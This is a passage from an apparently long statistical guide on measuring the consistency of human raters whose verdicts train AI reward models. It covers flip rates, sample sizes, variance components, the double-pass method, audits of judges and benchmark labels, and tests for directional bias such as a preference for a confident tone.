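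The justification drew on the swapped-in answer in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5% it described the answer the participant had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace to either. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly said that the answer was not the one chosen, so the 91% counted as undetected includes cases where participants noticed something but did not object.

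For a consistency check, it makes little difference whether the participants missed the swap or noticed it and didn't object. A developer who relied on such a page would have recorded 182 justifications for choices that nobody had made. However, the experiment does not show how stable the participants' preferences were, because nobody judged the pairs again. A rater with firm preferences may overlook a swap, and one who catches every swap may still choose differently when shown the same pair again without being told.

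### Careless raters

A rater who guesses between two answers flips on half of all repeats. If 10% of raters guess and the rest flip on 15% of repeats, the measured rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 50% = 18.5%. Other forms of carelessness lower the rate. Someone who always clicks left never flips if the order stays the same, but flips every time if it is reversed. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the length of runs of identical labels drifted for two of their three raters. This pattern suggests that the raters were labeling without paying attention, which may make them look very consistent.

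Catch items, which have an obvious right answer, can identify both kinds of carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical answers, and raters gave 46 of 48 the highest similarity score. In a preference study, catch items could pair a correct answer with a plainly wrong one and show the correct answer on the left half the time.

The rule for excluding raters should depend on the catch items, not on the flips. If every rater has a true flip rate of 20% and sees 20 repeats, about 9% of them will flip on more than 6 repeats by chance. Dropping these raters lowers the average measured flip rate to 18.3%, even though they are no less consistent than the others.

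Abercrombie and colleagues found that their 16 raters agreed with themselves between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time. A few guessers among otherwise reliable raters would have produced a much wider spread, so carelessness is not the main reason for inconsistency in every study.

### Learning and drift

Raters may also change because they get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label dialogues for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

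The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, yet on average raters kept only 65% of the labels for each technique. The changes favored some techniques over others, whereas random slips should have produced roughly equal gains and losses for each one. The label for "labeling" a person became 46% more common, and the label for "liking" became 25% less common. Raters most often replaced "liking" with "labeling."

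It is less clear whether the raters had improved. Markiewicz and colleagues think they had, especially the experts, whose agreement with each other rose slightly. An AI model given 30 of the later labels as examples also matched the labels on the other dialogues a little better than one given earlier labels (0.536 against 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the raters had labeled those other dialogues after a session that clarified the instructions, so the later labels may match them better because both reflect the same habits, right or wrong. Raters also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, but they reported a higher workload and rated their own performance lower. Without correct answers to compare against, there is no way to tell from speed alone whether they had become more skilled or were rushing.

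A third showing helps to separate lasting changes from noise. Let f be the flip rate from random noise alone, and suppose a rater permanently changes her view on a share L of two-answer items between the first and second showings. Then

flip rate between first and second showings = f + L × (1 − 2f)

With f = 18% and L = 10%, the flip rate between the first and second showings is 24.4%. If the rater's views have settled by the second showing, the flip rate between the second and third is 18%. Dividing the 6.4-point difference by 1 − 2f = 0.64 gives 10%, the share of items on which she changed her mind. If her standards keep drifting, the first and third verdicts will differ more often than the second and third.

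Practice items before the first showing let raters do most of their learning early. Some drift may remain even among experienced professionals. In the fingerprint study, 85 of 1,403 repeated decisions changed from rejecting a print as a basis for identification to accepting it, and 59 changed the other way, a net shift of 1.9% on identical prints. A study that alters items and looks for a shift therefore needs identical repeats as a control.

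### How many repeats

If a study measures a flip rate f on n independent repeats, its standard error is

standard error = √(f × (1 − f) / n)

For a rate of 20% and 100 repeats, this is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%.

Suppose the question is whether a team's flip rate is above a known benchmark of 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 25% at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

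n = (1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.25 × 0.75))² / 0.05² = 528 repeats

With 250 repeats, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the study would miss a true 5-point difference half the time. If both rates are unknown, as when the study compares two teams, each team needs about 1,100 repeats.

These numbers assume that every repeat is independent. Several repeats from one rater contain less information, because some raters are more inconsistent than others. To correct for this, multiply the required number by

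1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of repeats per rater and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the variance of raters' true flip rates divided by f × (1 − f). At a flip rate of 20%, a ρ of 0.005 means that raters' true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a ρ of 0.05 means about 9 points. The table shows what it takes to distinguish 25% from the benchmark of 20%:

| Repeats per rater | Total needed if ρ = 0.005 | Total needed if ρ = 0.05 |
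|---|---|---|
| 5 | 539 (108 raters) | 634 (127 raters) |
| 20 | 579 (29 raters) | 1,030 (52 raters) |
| 50 | 658 (14 raters) | 1,822 (37 raters) |

The figures from Abercrombie and colleagues imply a ρ near 0.005. Their raters' self-agreement had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over 200 repeats each, and chance alone would produce about 3.1. But the researchers recruited only people with a 100% approval rate for earlier work on the platform. A less selected group may vary more, so a ρ of 0.05 is a safer assumption for planning.

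Items vary too, and in that study they varied much more than raters did. Self-agreement on individual texts had a standard deviation of 16.3 points, of which chance explains about 11. The corresponding ρ for items is about 0.08. When 16 raters all repeat the same texts, this alone multiplies the required number by 1 + 15 × 0.08 = 2.2. The fingerprint study had the same pattern. Examiners changed decisions on only 2 of the 257 matching pairs where they had initially been unanimous about whether they could make an identification, but on 44 of the other 132.

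### Dividing a fixed budget

It is therefore best to spread repeats over many raters and give each rater her own random sample of items. Suppose a developer can pay for 6,000 verdicts, a fifth of them repeats. With 60 raters who give 100 verdicts each, every rater judges 80 items and then judges 20 of them again. If ρ is 0.05, the 1,200 repeats are equivalent to 1,200 / 1.95 = 615 independent ones, which is enough for the comparison above. With 30 raters who give 200 verdicts each, the same 1,200 repeats are equivalent to only 407. Ten raters could never provide the equivalent of more than 200 (10 / 0.05), however many items they repeated. If half the raters are likely to drop out before the second showing, the developer has to recruit twice as many.

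Showing each item twice is usually enough. If a project is already collecting first verdicts, showing 600 items a second time measures a flip rate of 20% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Using the same number of extra verdicts to show 300 items two more times gives a standard error of 1.8 points, assuming independent errors and ignoring differences between raters. A third showing is still useful for a small random subset, to check for learning.

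### Published baselines

Measured flip rates range widely:

| Study | Raters and task | Delay | Repeats | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 users comparing AI answers | 3 days | 75 | 32.0% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers labeling texts | 2 weeks | 3,200 | 25.8% |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 examiners, prints from different fingers | 7 months | 645 | 14.1% |
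| Ulery and colleagues | 72 examiners, prints from the same finger | 7 months | 792 | 9.7% |

The first row is closest to the judgments developers use to train AI systems, but also the least precise. The 95% interval for the 68.0% self-agreement runs from 57% to 79%, ignoring differences between raters. Participants agreed with themselves on 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where their first preference was strong and on 58.6% of the 29 where it was slight. The 15-point difference has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences to test their model. Participants initially preferred one answer in all 75 comparisons, although they called the answers "about the same" in 18% of the main study's verdicts. The 32% flip rate counts changes from a preference to a tie as well as complete reversals.

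Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so a random sample of texts would probably give a lower rate than the crowdworkers' 25.8%. Their choice does not distort the result in the way that choosing texts by the crowdworkers' own first verdicts would. Abercrombie and colleagues note that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found almost the same rate, 25.5%, for hate speech labels over a similar period.

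The number of possible verdicts also affects self-agreement. The crowdworkers agreed with themselves on 74.4% and 80.5% of items in the two tasks with two labels, and on 69.2% and 72.6% in the two tasks with three. Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that the first two tasks were easier, but having fewer labels would also raise self-agreement. In the fingerprint study, self-agreement on print quality fell from 89.7% to 84.6% when the analysis used three grades instead of two.

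A researcher also has to decide in advance which part of a verdict to compare. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed the labeling scheme. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than before. A line-by-line comparison counts every line in between as a flip. The study had only one reader, so we can't tell how common this is.

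Medicine offers few baselines. Dlugos and colleagues classified only 3 of the 14 studies in their review as occasion noise, and the only reversal rates they report for repeated cases come from Rutkow's survey of surgeons. The average reversal rate over the survey's 19 test cases is roughly 22%, using the midpoint of each reported range. The review probably missed many relevant studies because it searched a single database for "noise" or "random variability", while researchers often call the same thing repeatability or intra-rater reliability. The section "Deciding how much inconsistency is a warning sign" adds figures from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings.

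## Estimating how much of the variance is occasion noise

Generalizability theory splits the variance of a set of verdicts into differences between items, level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions, the examiner and the day as well as on the pupil. Robert Brennan later wrote a standard textbook on it.

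### The model

Suppose every rater scores every item on at least two occasions. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + item-by-rater effect + rater-by-occasion effect + residual

Each effect is a deviation that averages to zero. If the effects are independent, their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance of the scores. The table gives invented values for a scale from 0 to 100.

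| Component | What it measures | Kind of noise | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Differences between items in their average score | None | 200 | 14.1 |
| Rater | Differences between raters in their long-run average | Level noise | 40 | 6.3 |
| Item-by-rater | A rater's lasting view of a particular item | Stable pattern noise | 80 | 8.9 |
| Rater-by-occasion | A sitting in which a rater is stricter or more generous with everything | Occasion noise | 10 | 3.2 |
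| Residual | A change in one rater's verdict on one item on one occasion | Occasion noise | 70 | 8.4 |

Occasion noise has a variance of 10 + 70 = 80, or a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. When a rater scores the same item on two occasions, both scores contain this noise, so their difference has a variance of 160 and a standard deviation of about 12.6. If the noise is normally distributed, about 24% of repeats will differ by 15 points or more, so the rater who gave an answer 70 on Monday and 55 on Friday would not be unusual on this team.

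System noise has a variance of 40 + 80 + 80 = 200, so the difference between two raters' scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 200) = 20 points.

The full theory has two more terms, for occasion effects that all raters share. They matter when all raters work through the same sessions, for instance if a training meeting between the first and second showing makes the whole team stricter. When raters choose their own working times, these effects merge with the rater-by-occasion effect and the residual.

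### Why one occasion is not enough

A noise audit without repeats can estimate only the sum of the item-by-rater variance and the residual variance, 80 + 70 = 150, because the two effects always occur together. It also can't separate a rater's mood on the day from her usual strictness, so it estimates the level variance as 50 instead of 40.

A single-occasion audit would give the same results, including the 150, for a team whose raters have lasting personal tastes and no residual noise as for a team whose raters have no lasting tastes and a residual variance of 150. If both teams judged the items again, the first team's scores would differ from their earlier ones with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the second team's with a standard deviation of 17.9.

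A single-occasion audit sets an upper limit on occasion noise, because occasion noise cannot exceed system noise. Here the limit is 200, two and a half times the true value.

### From scores to components

Suppose 20 raters each score 50 items on two occasions, giving 2,000 scores. An analysis of variance computes a mean square for each source. For raters, this is the variance of the 20 raters' averages multiplied by 100, the number of scores in each average. Because the averages also contain some noise from the other sources, each mean square mixes several components:

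| Source | Components in the mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | residual | 70 |
| Item-by-rater | residual + 2 × item-by-rater | 230 |
| Rater-by-occasion | residual + 50 × rater-by-occasion | 570 |
| Rater | residual + 2 × item-by-rater + 50 × rater-by-occasion + 100 × rater | 4,730 |
| Item | residual + 2 × item-by-rater + 40 × item | 8,230 |

The multipliers are the numbers of scores that share an effect. Each rater scores each item twice, for example, and gives 50 scores per sitting. Working backwards from the mean squares gives the components:

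- residual = 70
- item-by-rater = (230 − 70) / 2 = 80
- rater-by-occasion = (570 − 70) / 50 = 10
- rater = (4,730 − 230 − 570 + 70) / 100 = 40
- item = (8,230 − 230) / 40 = 200

Real estimates scatter around these values. With normally distributed effects, the standard error is about 5 for the occasion noise variance of 80, but about 15 for the level noise variance of 40, because a study of this size has 1,000 pairs of repeated scores for estimating occasion noise and only 20 raters for estimating level noise. If the true component is small, its estimate can come out negative. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero.

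Occasion noise alone can be estimated without an analysis of variance, by taking half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for each item. In the example, the average squared difference is 160, so the estimate is 80. The scores of 70 and 55 give an estimate of 15² / 2 = 112.5, though a single pair is far too little to rely on. The 56.25 in the first section is the variance of those two scores around their own average. It is too low by half as an estimate of the rater's noise in general, because the average of two scores lies closer to them than her long-run average does.

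This shortcut treats a shift shared by all raters as noise. If everyone scores 4 points higher the second time, the estimate rises from 80 to 88. Subtracting the average difference from each difference before squaring removes the shift.

Most rating projects have gaps, because no rater judges everything and only some items come back. A mixed model handles such data. It estimates all the components together by finding the values that best explain the scores. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula is

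`score ~ showing + (1|item) + (1|rater) + (1|item:rater) + (1|rater:sitting)`

"Showing" records whether the rater is seeing the item for the first or second time, and including it removes a shared shift. Each term in parentheses is one component, and the program also reports the residual. Verdicts on items that a rater saw only once help to estimate the item and rater components, but dividing the 150 into 80 and 70 requires the repeats. With the previous section's plan of 60 raters and 20 repeats each, the estimate of the residual variance of 70 would have a standard error of about 3.

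The rate of exact agreement is a poor substitute for these calculations. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that wine experts at a major American competition gave the same score to only 18% of the wines they tasted twice, but that figure depends heavily on how fine the scale is. With the occasion noise in the example, a rater would repeat her exact score about 3% of the time on a scale of whole points, and about 30% of the time if she rounded to the nearest ten.

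### The intraclass correlation

Many studies summarize consistency with an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that two verdicts on the same item have in common. Its value depends on who gives the two verdicts.

Ratings of an item by two different raters share only the item effect, so their intraclass correlation is 200 / 400 = 0.50. Ratings by the same rater on two occasions also share her overall level and her lasting view of the item, which raises the correlation to (200 + 40 + 80) / 400 = 0.80. Some studies ignore differences in level between raters because only each rater's ranking of the items matters for their purposes. Leaving out the rater and rater-by-occasion components raises the first figure to 200 / 350 = 0.57. An intraclass correlation reported without its type could be any of these three.

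The correlations also depend on the items. If the researchers had picked answers of more similar quality, with an item variance of 50 instead of 200, the correlation between raters would fall to 0.20 and a rater's correlation with herself to 0.68. Occasion noise would still be 8.9 points. A study should therefore report the components themselves, which are easier to compare across sets of items. The section "Deciding how much inconsistency is a warning sign" discusses cut-offs.

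The components also show how much it matters whose verdicts a developer averages:

| Verdicts averaged per item | Noise variance | Item variance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 0.50 |
| Four from one rater, on separate occasions | 40 + 80 + 80 / 4 = 140 | 0.59 |
| One from each of four raters | 200 / 4 = 50 | 0.80 |

Both four-verdict designs cost the same, but the one with four raters removes 75% of the noise variance, while the other removes only 30%.

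### Choices between two answers

When a rater chooses between two answers, let p be the probability that she makes her more usual choice. If her choices on two occasions are independent, she flips when she makes the usual choice once and the unusual one once:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The ChatGPT users in the previous section agreed with themselves 68% of the time, so their flip rate was 32%. If all their pairs were alike and every verdict were a choice between the two answers, p would be 0.8, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

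Pairs are rarely alike. A rater may be certain about some and guess on others, and very different mixtures produce the same flip rate:

| Mixture of pairs | Flip rate | How often she makes her usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.8 | 32% | 80% |
| 56% with p = 0.9, 44% toss-ups | 32% | 72.5% |
| 36% certain, 64% toss-ups | 32% | 68% |

Every mixture with this flip rate falls between 68% and 80%. The best possible accuracy for a model predicting the rater's next choice lies in the same range, because the model can do no better than predict her usual choice. A reward model that predicts 75% of such choices may already be as accurate as possible, or may have a little room to improve.

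Showing every pair a third time does not help identify the mixture, because the chance of three identical choices, 1 − 3p(1 − p), depends only on the average flip rate and is 52% for every row of the table. Four showings would help slightly, since the rater would make the same choice all four times on 41% of pairs in the first row and 44% in the last. It is cheaper to ask raters how sure they are and compare the flip rates of sure and unsure verdicts.

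The components still apply to choices. If one answer is coded as 0 and the other as 1, a flip has a squared difference of 1 and a repeated choice has a squared difference of 0, so the occasion noise variance is half the flip rate. Similarly, the system noise variance is half the rate at which different raters disagree. Suppose two raters disagree on 40% of pairs. If each rater flips on 32%, occasion noise accounts for 0.16 / 0.20 = 80% of the system noise variance, and most of the disagreement comes from raters changing their own choices. If each flips on only 10%, occasion noise accounts for 25%, and most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters.

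### The double-pass method

Perception researchers have measured this kind of inconsistency since the 1960s, in experiments on sight and hearing. In a typical trial, a participant sees two noisy patches on a screen and chooses the one that also contains a faint target. After 50 or 100 trials, the researchers show the same patches again, with every random dot unchanged, so any change in the participant's answer must come from the participant. Researchers call the cause internal noise, which includes blinks, lapses of attention and random activity in the brain.

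The double-pass method uses two results, the share of answers that were correct and the share that were the same on both passes. It assumes that each patch produces an impression and that the participant picks the patch with the stronger one. The target adds a fixed amount to the impression. The random dots add external noise, which is the same on both passes, and the participant adds internal noise, which is new each time. A stronger target makes answers more accurate and more consistent, and internal noise makes them less so, but the two affect accuracy and consistency in different proportions, so only one combination of target strength and internal noise fits both results.

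For example, suppose a participant is right on 75% of trials. If she repeats 84% of her answers, her internal noise has about half the standard deviation of the external noise. If she repeats 77%, the ratio is about 0.8, and if she repeats 71%, it is about 1.3.

By 2010, one perception laboratory had collected 419 usable estimates of this ratio from 40 participants in 20 projects. The average was about 1.3, which means that participants' own noise affected their answers more than the random variation the researchers had added to the images and sounds. The ratio was between 0.8 and 0.9 for simple patches of light, about 1.7 for sounds and about 1.9 for images that require depth perception. The laboratory had discarded about 11% of its estimates as implausibly high or low, and including them would raise the average to 1.8.

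One project in the collection varied the strength of the target from half to twice the level that participants could just detect. Accuracy and agreement changed greatly, but the estimated internal noise stayed about the same. This stability is the method's main advantage over a plain flip rate, which falls whenever the task gets easier.

Raters of AI answers face no controlled dots, so the differences between the answers have to take the place of external noise. In the worked example, a rater's lasting impressions of two random answers differ with a variance of 2 × (200 + 80) = 560, and the residual noise in the comparison has a variance of 2 × 70 = 140. Her level and her mood that day affect both answers equally and cancel out. The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.5. If the effects follow a normal distribution,

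agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(560 / 700) / π = 79.5%

She would flip on about 20% of random pairs. If the pairs were half as different, the same amount of noise would make her flip on 33%. So one project may have a higher flip rate than another only because its developers compared more similar answers.

The same formula gives a ratio of about 0.93 for the 68% agreement of the ChatGPT users. At that ratio, they would make their usual choice about 76% of the time, which is between the extremes in the table above. Both estimates depend on the assumption that differences between their pairs follow a normal distribution.

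Results from perception research may also not carry over because the laboratory repeated trials within the same block of 100, so participants saw both versions in one session. This works for random dots, which nobody remembers, but it leaves out day-to-day changes.

### An audit of federal judges

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take their main example of the different kinds of noise from an audit in which each judge sentenced each case only once. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analyzes the audit, in which 208 active federal judges in the United States set prison terms for 16 invented cases of robbery or fraud. Each judge received the cases on cards during a 90-minute interview. The average prison term was 7 years.

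*Noise* gives a system noise of 3.4 years and a level noise of 2.4 years, and concludes that level noise and pattern noise contribute about equally. The mean squares that Clancy and colleagues published, 116 for judges and 12.2 for the judge-by-case remainder, give a different result. Since each judge sentenced 16 offenders, the level noise variance is (116 − 12.2) / 16 = 6.5, about half the remainder's variance of 12.2. The remainder contains both pattern noise and occasion noise.

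| Standard deviation in years | *Noise* | From the published mean squares |
|---|---|---|
| System noise | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Level noise | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Pattern noise, including occasion noise | 2.4 | 3.5 |

By this calculation, pattern noise accounts for about 65% of the system noise variance rather than half. The difference may come from how *Noise* averages across cases. If one case has a standard deviation of 1 year and another has 6, the average of the two is 3.5, but the square root of their average variance is 4.3. Only the second figure fits the equation, which adds squared noises. The choice also changes the estimated difference between the sentences two randomly chosen judges would give. The book puts this at 3.8 years on average, and the larger figure would make it 4.9.

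Neither calculation isolates occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues distinguished disagreement between judges from a judge's own inconsistency over time, but they studied only the disagreement between judges and warned that their results probably understate the total. Kahneman and his co-authors admit that they ignored occasion noise, but argue that it was probably small because experienced judges have settled views about crimes and defendants.

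The cases allow a rough test of that argument because they varied in six characteristics that applied to every case, such as the type of crime and the offender's criminal record. Judges' different reactions to these characteristics explain 22.8% of the total variance in prison terms, about two thirds of the judge-by-case remainder. If the remainder were purely random noise, the six characteristics would explain only 40% of it, because they account for six of the 15 independent comparisons that 16 cases allow. Judges therefore responded to particular kinds of case in patterned ways.

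The remaining nine comparisons have a mean square of about 6.7. This is an upper limit on the variance of random slips, because these comparisons include some patterned differences. The limit is a little over a third of the system noise variance, so the data are compatible with either small or fairly large occasion noise. It leaves out any mood that made a judge harsher that day on everyone, or on every robber.

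The researchers also asked each judge how much each characteristic should affect a sentence. The answers correlated strongly with the sentences the judges gave, in some cases above 0.9. Since both came from the same interview, this is evidence that judges were consistent within an hour and a half, but not evidence that they would be consistent from one week to the next.

Judges' average severity explained 21% of the variance in prison terms but 55% of the variance in supervised time, where the cases explained only 1%. Auditing one kind of verdict therefore tells you little about another, even when the same people give both.

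### An audit of labels for AI benchmarks

The noise audit of commonsense benchmarks mentioned in the first section has the same gap. In its larger part, 244 crowdworkers judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. Five workers labeled each of the 2,000 sentences, and no worker saw the same sentence twice. The five agreed on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497, and split three to two on 254.

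Two labels differ in 40% of the possible pairs when one worker dissents and in 60% when two do. On average, then, two workers disagreed on

(497 × 0.4 + 254 × 0.6) / 2,000 = 17.6%

of sentences. System noise has a variance of 0.088, half that rate, and a standard deviation of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since occasion noise cannot exceed system noise, the workers' average flip rate could not have been above 17.6% unless their standards changed between showings. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that figure.

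The audit found much more pattern noise than level noise, both among the crowdworkers and six annotators on a separate benchmark. That conclusion is plausible, but the audit's formulas differ from the variance components above. It measured pattern noise by how much the spread of labels varied from sentence to sentence. If four workers had accepted each sentence and one had rejected it, the spread would have been the same everywhere and the measure would have been zero, even though two workers picked at random would have disagreed 40% of the time.

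The researchers measured level noise as the standard deviation of workers' average labels, without correcting for chance. About half the sentences were plausible, and each worker saw a random selection. Workers' averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from this selection alone if each labeled 40 sentences, and 5 points if each labeled 100. When the researchers kept only workers with many labels, the measured level noise dropped below 5 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce, so those workers may hardly have differed in level at all. The calculation from mean squares removes this chance variation.

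The missing repeats also limit what the audit can show about AI systems. ChatGPT matched the majority label on 95 of 100 sentences where workers were unanimous, but on only 70 of 100 where they split three to two. If the workers on the split sentences held firm but opposite views, the majority label depends on who was asked, and a larger and more varied panel would describe the disagreement better. If they were guessing, the label depends on luck, and a clearer question might help more. Showing each worker some of these sentences again would distinguish the two cases.

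### Errors that the noise components miss

A variance component measures how much verdicts vary, but doesn't identify the cause. The rater in the first section gave 70 to confident answers she read in a hurry and 55 to everything else. Suppose half the answers sound confident and she hurries through half her sittings. Her scores then have a variance of 42.2, which splits equally between a lasting difference between confident and plain answers, a difference between hurried and unhurried sittings, and a residual. The last two parts, two thirds of the variance, would count as occasion noise, even though she gives the extra 15 points only to answers with a confident tone, which an optimizer can supply.

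An error that all raters share on all occasions adds nothing to any noise component, because noise is measured from differences between verdicts on the same item. If every rater gives every answer 15 points too many, only the overall average changes. For the audit of judges, *Noise* treats the average sentence in each case as if it were the just one, but acknowledges that this is wrong in reality, for example because of racial discrimination.

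A shared error that follows a feature of the items does affect one component, the item variance, where it looks like real differences in quality. Suppose that half the answers sound confident, that tone has nothing to do with quality, and that every rater always gives confident answers 10 extra points. The overall average rises by 5 points, and 25 of the 200 points of item variance come from tone. Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise do not change. The error raises the intraclass correlation between raters from 175 / 375 = 0.47 to 200 / 400 = 0.50, so the raters look slightly more reliable because they all make the same mistake. To separate those 25 points from real differences in quality, researchers need an outside standard or versions of the same answer that differ only in tone.

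## Testing whether verdicts shift in one direction

To test whether a feature such as a confident tone affects verdicts, researchers can show raters the same answer with and without it. Some verdicts will differ by chance, and having raters judge an identical answer twice shows how many. The direction of the changes matters most, because random noise changes verdicts both ways, but if raters prefer confident answers, more verdicts will change in favour of the confident version than against it.

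Asking raters whether tone influenced them is no substitute for testing whether it did. In its review of the evidence on fingerprint examiners, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2017) rejected examiners' own assurances that a fact had not affected them, because people have little insight into what sways their judgments.

### The basic design

Suppose raters choose between two AI-written answers. Before the study starts, the researchers pick one answer in each pair at random as the target. Every rater judges each of her pairs twice. A random half of the pairs are the same both times. In the other half, the target makes the same claims both times but sounds plain on one showing and confident on the other. A flip towards confidence means that the rater chose the target only when it sounded confident, and a flip away is the reverse. In the unchanged pairs nothing favors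 the target, so raters should switch to it about as often as they switch away from it.

The order of the two versions should be random within each rater, so that she sees the confident version first in about half of her altered pairs. This matters most when raters approve or score single answers, because their standards may drift. Suppose a confident tone raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points, and the rate is also 3 points higher at the second sitting than at the first. If the plain version always comes first, the measured effect will be 8 points. If the confident version always comes first, it will be 2 points. Using each order equally often gives the correct 5 points.

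Rewriting an answer can change verdicts for reasons other than tone, for example by making the answer longer. The researchers measure this effect with a third group of pairs, in which they reword the target without changing its tone. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should also check that both versions make the same claims. If the confident version leaves out a warning that readers need, raters have a good reason to judge it differently.

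Raters should not know which feature the researchers are altering, or they may watch for it. Busey and Dror, in *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise*, compare tests that examiners know about to a driving test, which does not show how people usually drive.

### A worked example

Suppose each arm of the study has 400 repeats:

| | Identical repeats | Altered repeats |
|---|---|---|
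| Flips | 80 (20%) | 96 (24%) |
| Towards the target | 41 | 68 |
| Away from the target | 39 | 28 |
| Net shift | 0.5% | 10% |

By itself, the 24% flip rate on altered pairs might suggest that tone changes almost a quarter of verdicts. But raters flipped on 20% of pairs when nothing had changed, so the increase is only 4 points, and even that could be chance:

z = (0.24 − 0.20) / √(0.22 × 0.78 × 2 / 400) = 1.4

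Here 0.22 is the flip rate of the two arms combined. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if z were at least 1.96.

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, ignores the repeats on which the verdict stayed the same and checks whether the flips split evenly. If tone had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. For the altered repeats,

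chi-squared = (68 − 28)² / (68 + 28) = 16.7

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 16.7 or more about once in 20,000 studies. For the identical repeats, the same calculation gives 0.05.

The net shift is (68 − 28) / 400 = 10%. Its standard error is

standard error = √((flip rate − net shift²) / n) = √((0.24 − 0.01) / 400) = 2.4 percentage points

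so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. Subtracting the 0.5% net shift on identical repeats gives 9.5 points, with a larger standard error of 3.3. When the targets and the order are random, the subtraction is unnecessary, because the true net shift on identical repeats is zero. If the plain version had to come first every time, the subtraction would be worth the loss of precision, since it removes drift.

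### Why direction reveals more than the flip rate

The expected net shift equals the average change in the probability of choosing the target. The flip rate is not as simply related to the feature's effect, because the feature causes some flips and prevents others.

Suppose a rater would choose the plain target 10% of the time in half of the pairs and 90% of the time in the other half. If her verdicts are independent, she flips on 18% of identical repeats, with half of the flips in each direction. Now suppose the repeat gives the target a confident tone, which adds 10 percentage points to each probability. In the first half of the pairs, the target's chances rise from 10% to 20%, and the flip rate rises to 26%. In the second half, they rise from 90% to 100%, and the flip rate falls to 10%. The average flip rate is still 18%, but 14% of repeats now flip towards the confident answer and only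 4% flip away from it.

A researcher who compared only flip rates would conclude that tone had no effect. Detecting a net shift in one direction also takes much less data than detecting a change in the flip rate. With a flip rate of 24%, a study needs about 190 altered repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 10 percentage points. It needs about 1,700 repeats in each arm for the same chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 20% to 24%.

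### Repeated verdicts from the same raters

McNemar's test treats the 400 altered repeats as independent. If 20 raters supplied 20 each, and some are swayed much more by a confident tone than others, the result depends partly on who took part. Suppose the raters' true net shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average then rises from 2.4 to 4.1 points, and the 95% interval widens to between 1.5 and 18.5 points. The shift is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than a chi-squared of 16.7 suggests.

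The simplest remedy is to calculate the net shift for each rater and treat these 20 numbers as the data, for example in a t-test. This allows for differences between raters, but not for differences between pairs. When several raters judge the same pairs, a mixed logistic model can handle both. It predicts the log-odds that a rater chooses the target, which is the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it divided by the probability that she does not. In lme4, the formula is

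`chose_target ~ altered + showing + (1 + altered|rater) + (1 + altered|item) + (1|rater:item)`

with the function `glmer` and the option `family = binomial`. Each row of data is one verdict, and "altered" is 1 if the target sounded confident and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is the effect of tone. The terms `altered|rater` and `altered|item` let this effect vary between raters and between pairs, and the last term allows for a rater's lasting view of a pair, which both of her verdicts share.

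If tone affected all raters and pairs alike, the estimated odds ratio would be 68 / 28 = 2.4. Making the target sound confident would then raise the chance of choosing it from 50% to 71% for one rater, but from 10% to 21% for a rater who starts at 10%. Because the same odds ratio produces such different changes, a study should also report the net shift in percentage points.

When each rater gives only two verdicts on each pair, lme4's default method can estimate the last term badly, so it is worth checking that the model roughly agrees with the average of the raters' own net shifts.

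### Opposite shifts that cancel out

A feature can affect verdicts even when the average net shift is zero. Suppose a confident tone shifts 10 raters towards the target by 20 points and 10 others, who find confidence suspicious, away from it by 20 points. The average shift is zero, and McNemar's test will usually show no significant shift.

The spread of the individual net shifts reveals the problem. With 20 identical repeats per rater and a flip rate of 20%, chance alone gives the individual net shifts a standard deviation of √(0.20 / 20) = 10 points. On the altered repeats, the 20 raters' net shifts would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Chance contributes about 10 points here too, so the estimated standard deviation of the true shifts is

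√(22.4² − 10²) = 20 points

In the mixed model, the term `altered|rater` estimates this spread, though on the log-odds scale. The corresponding term for items detects shifts that cancel across pairs, as when raters favor a confident tone in answers about history but distrust it in answers about medicine.

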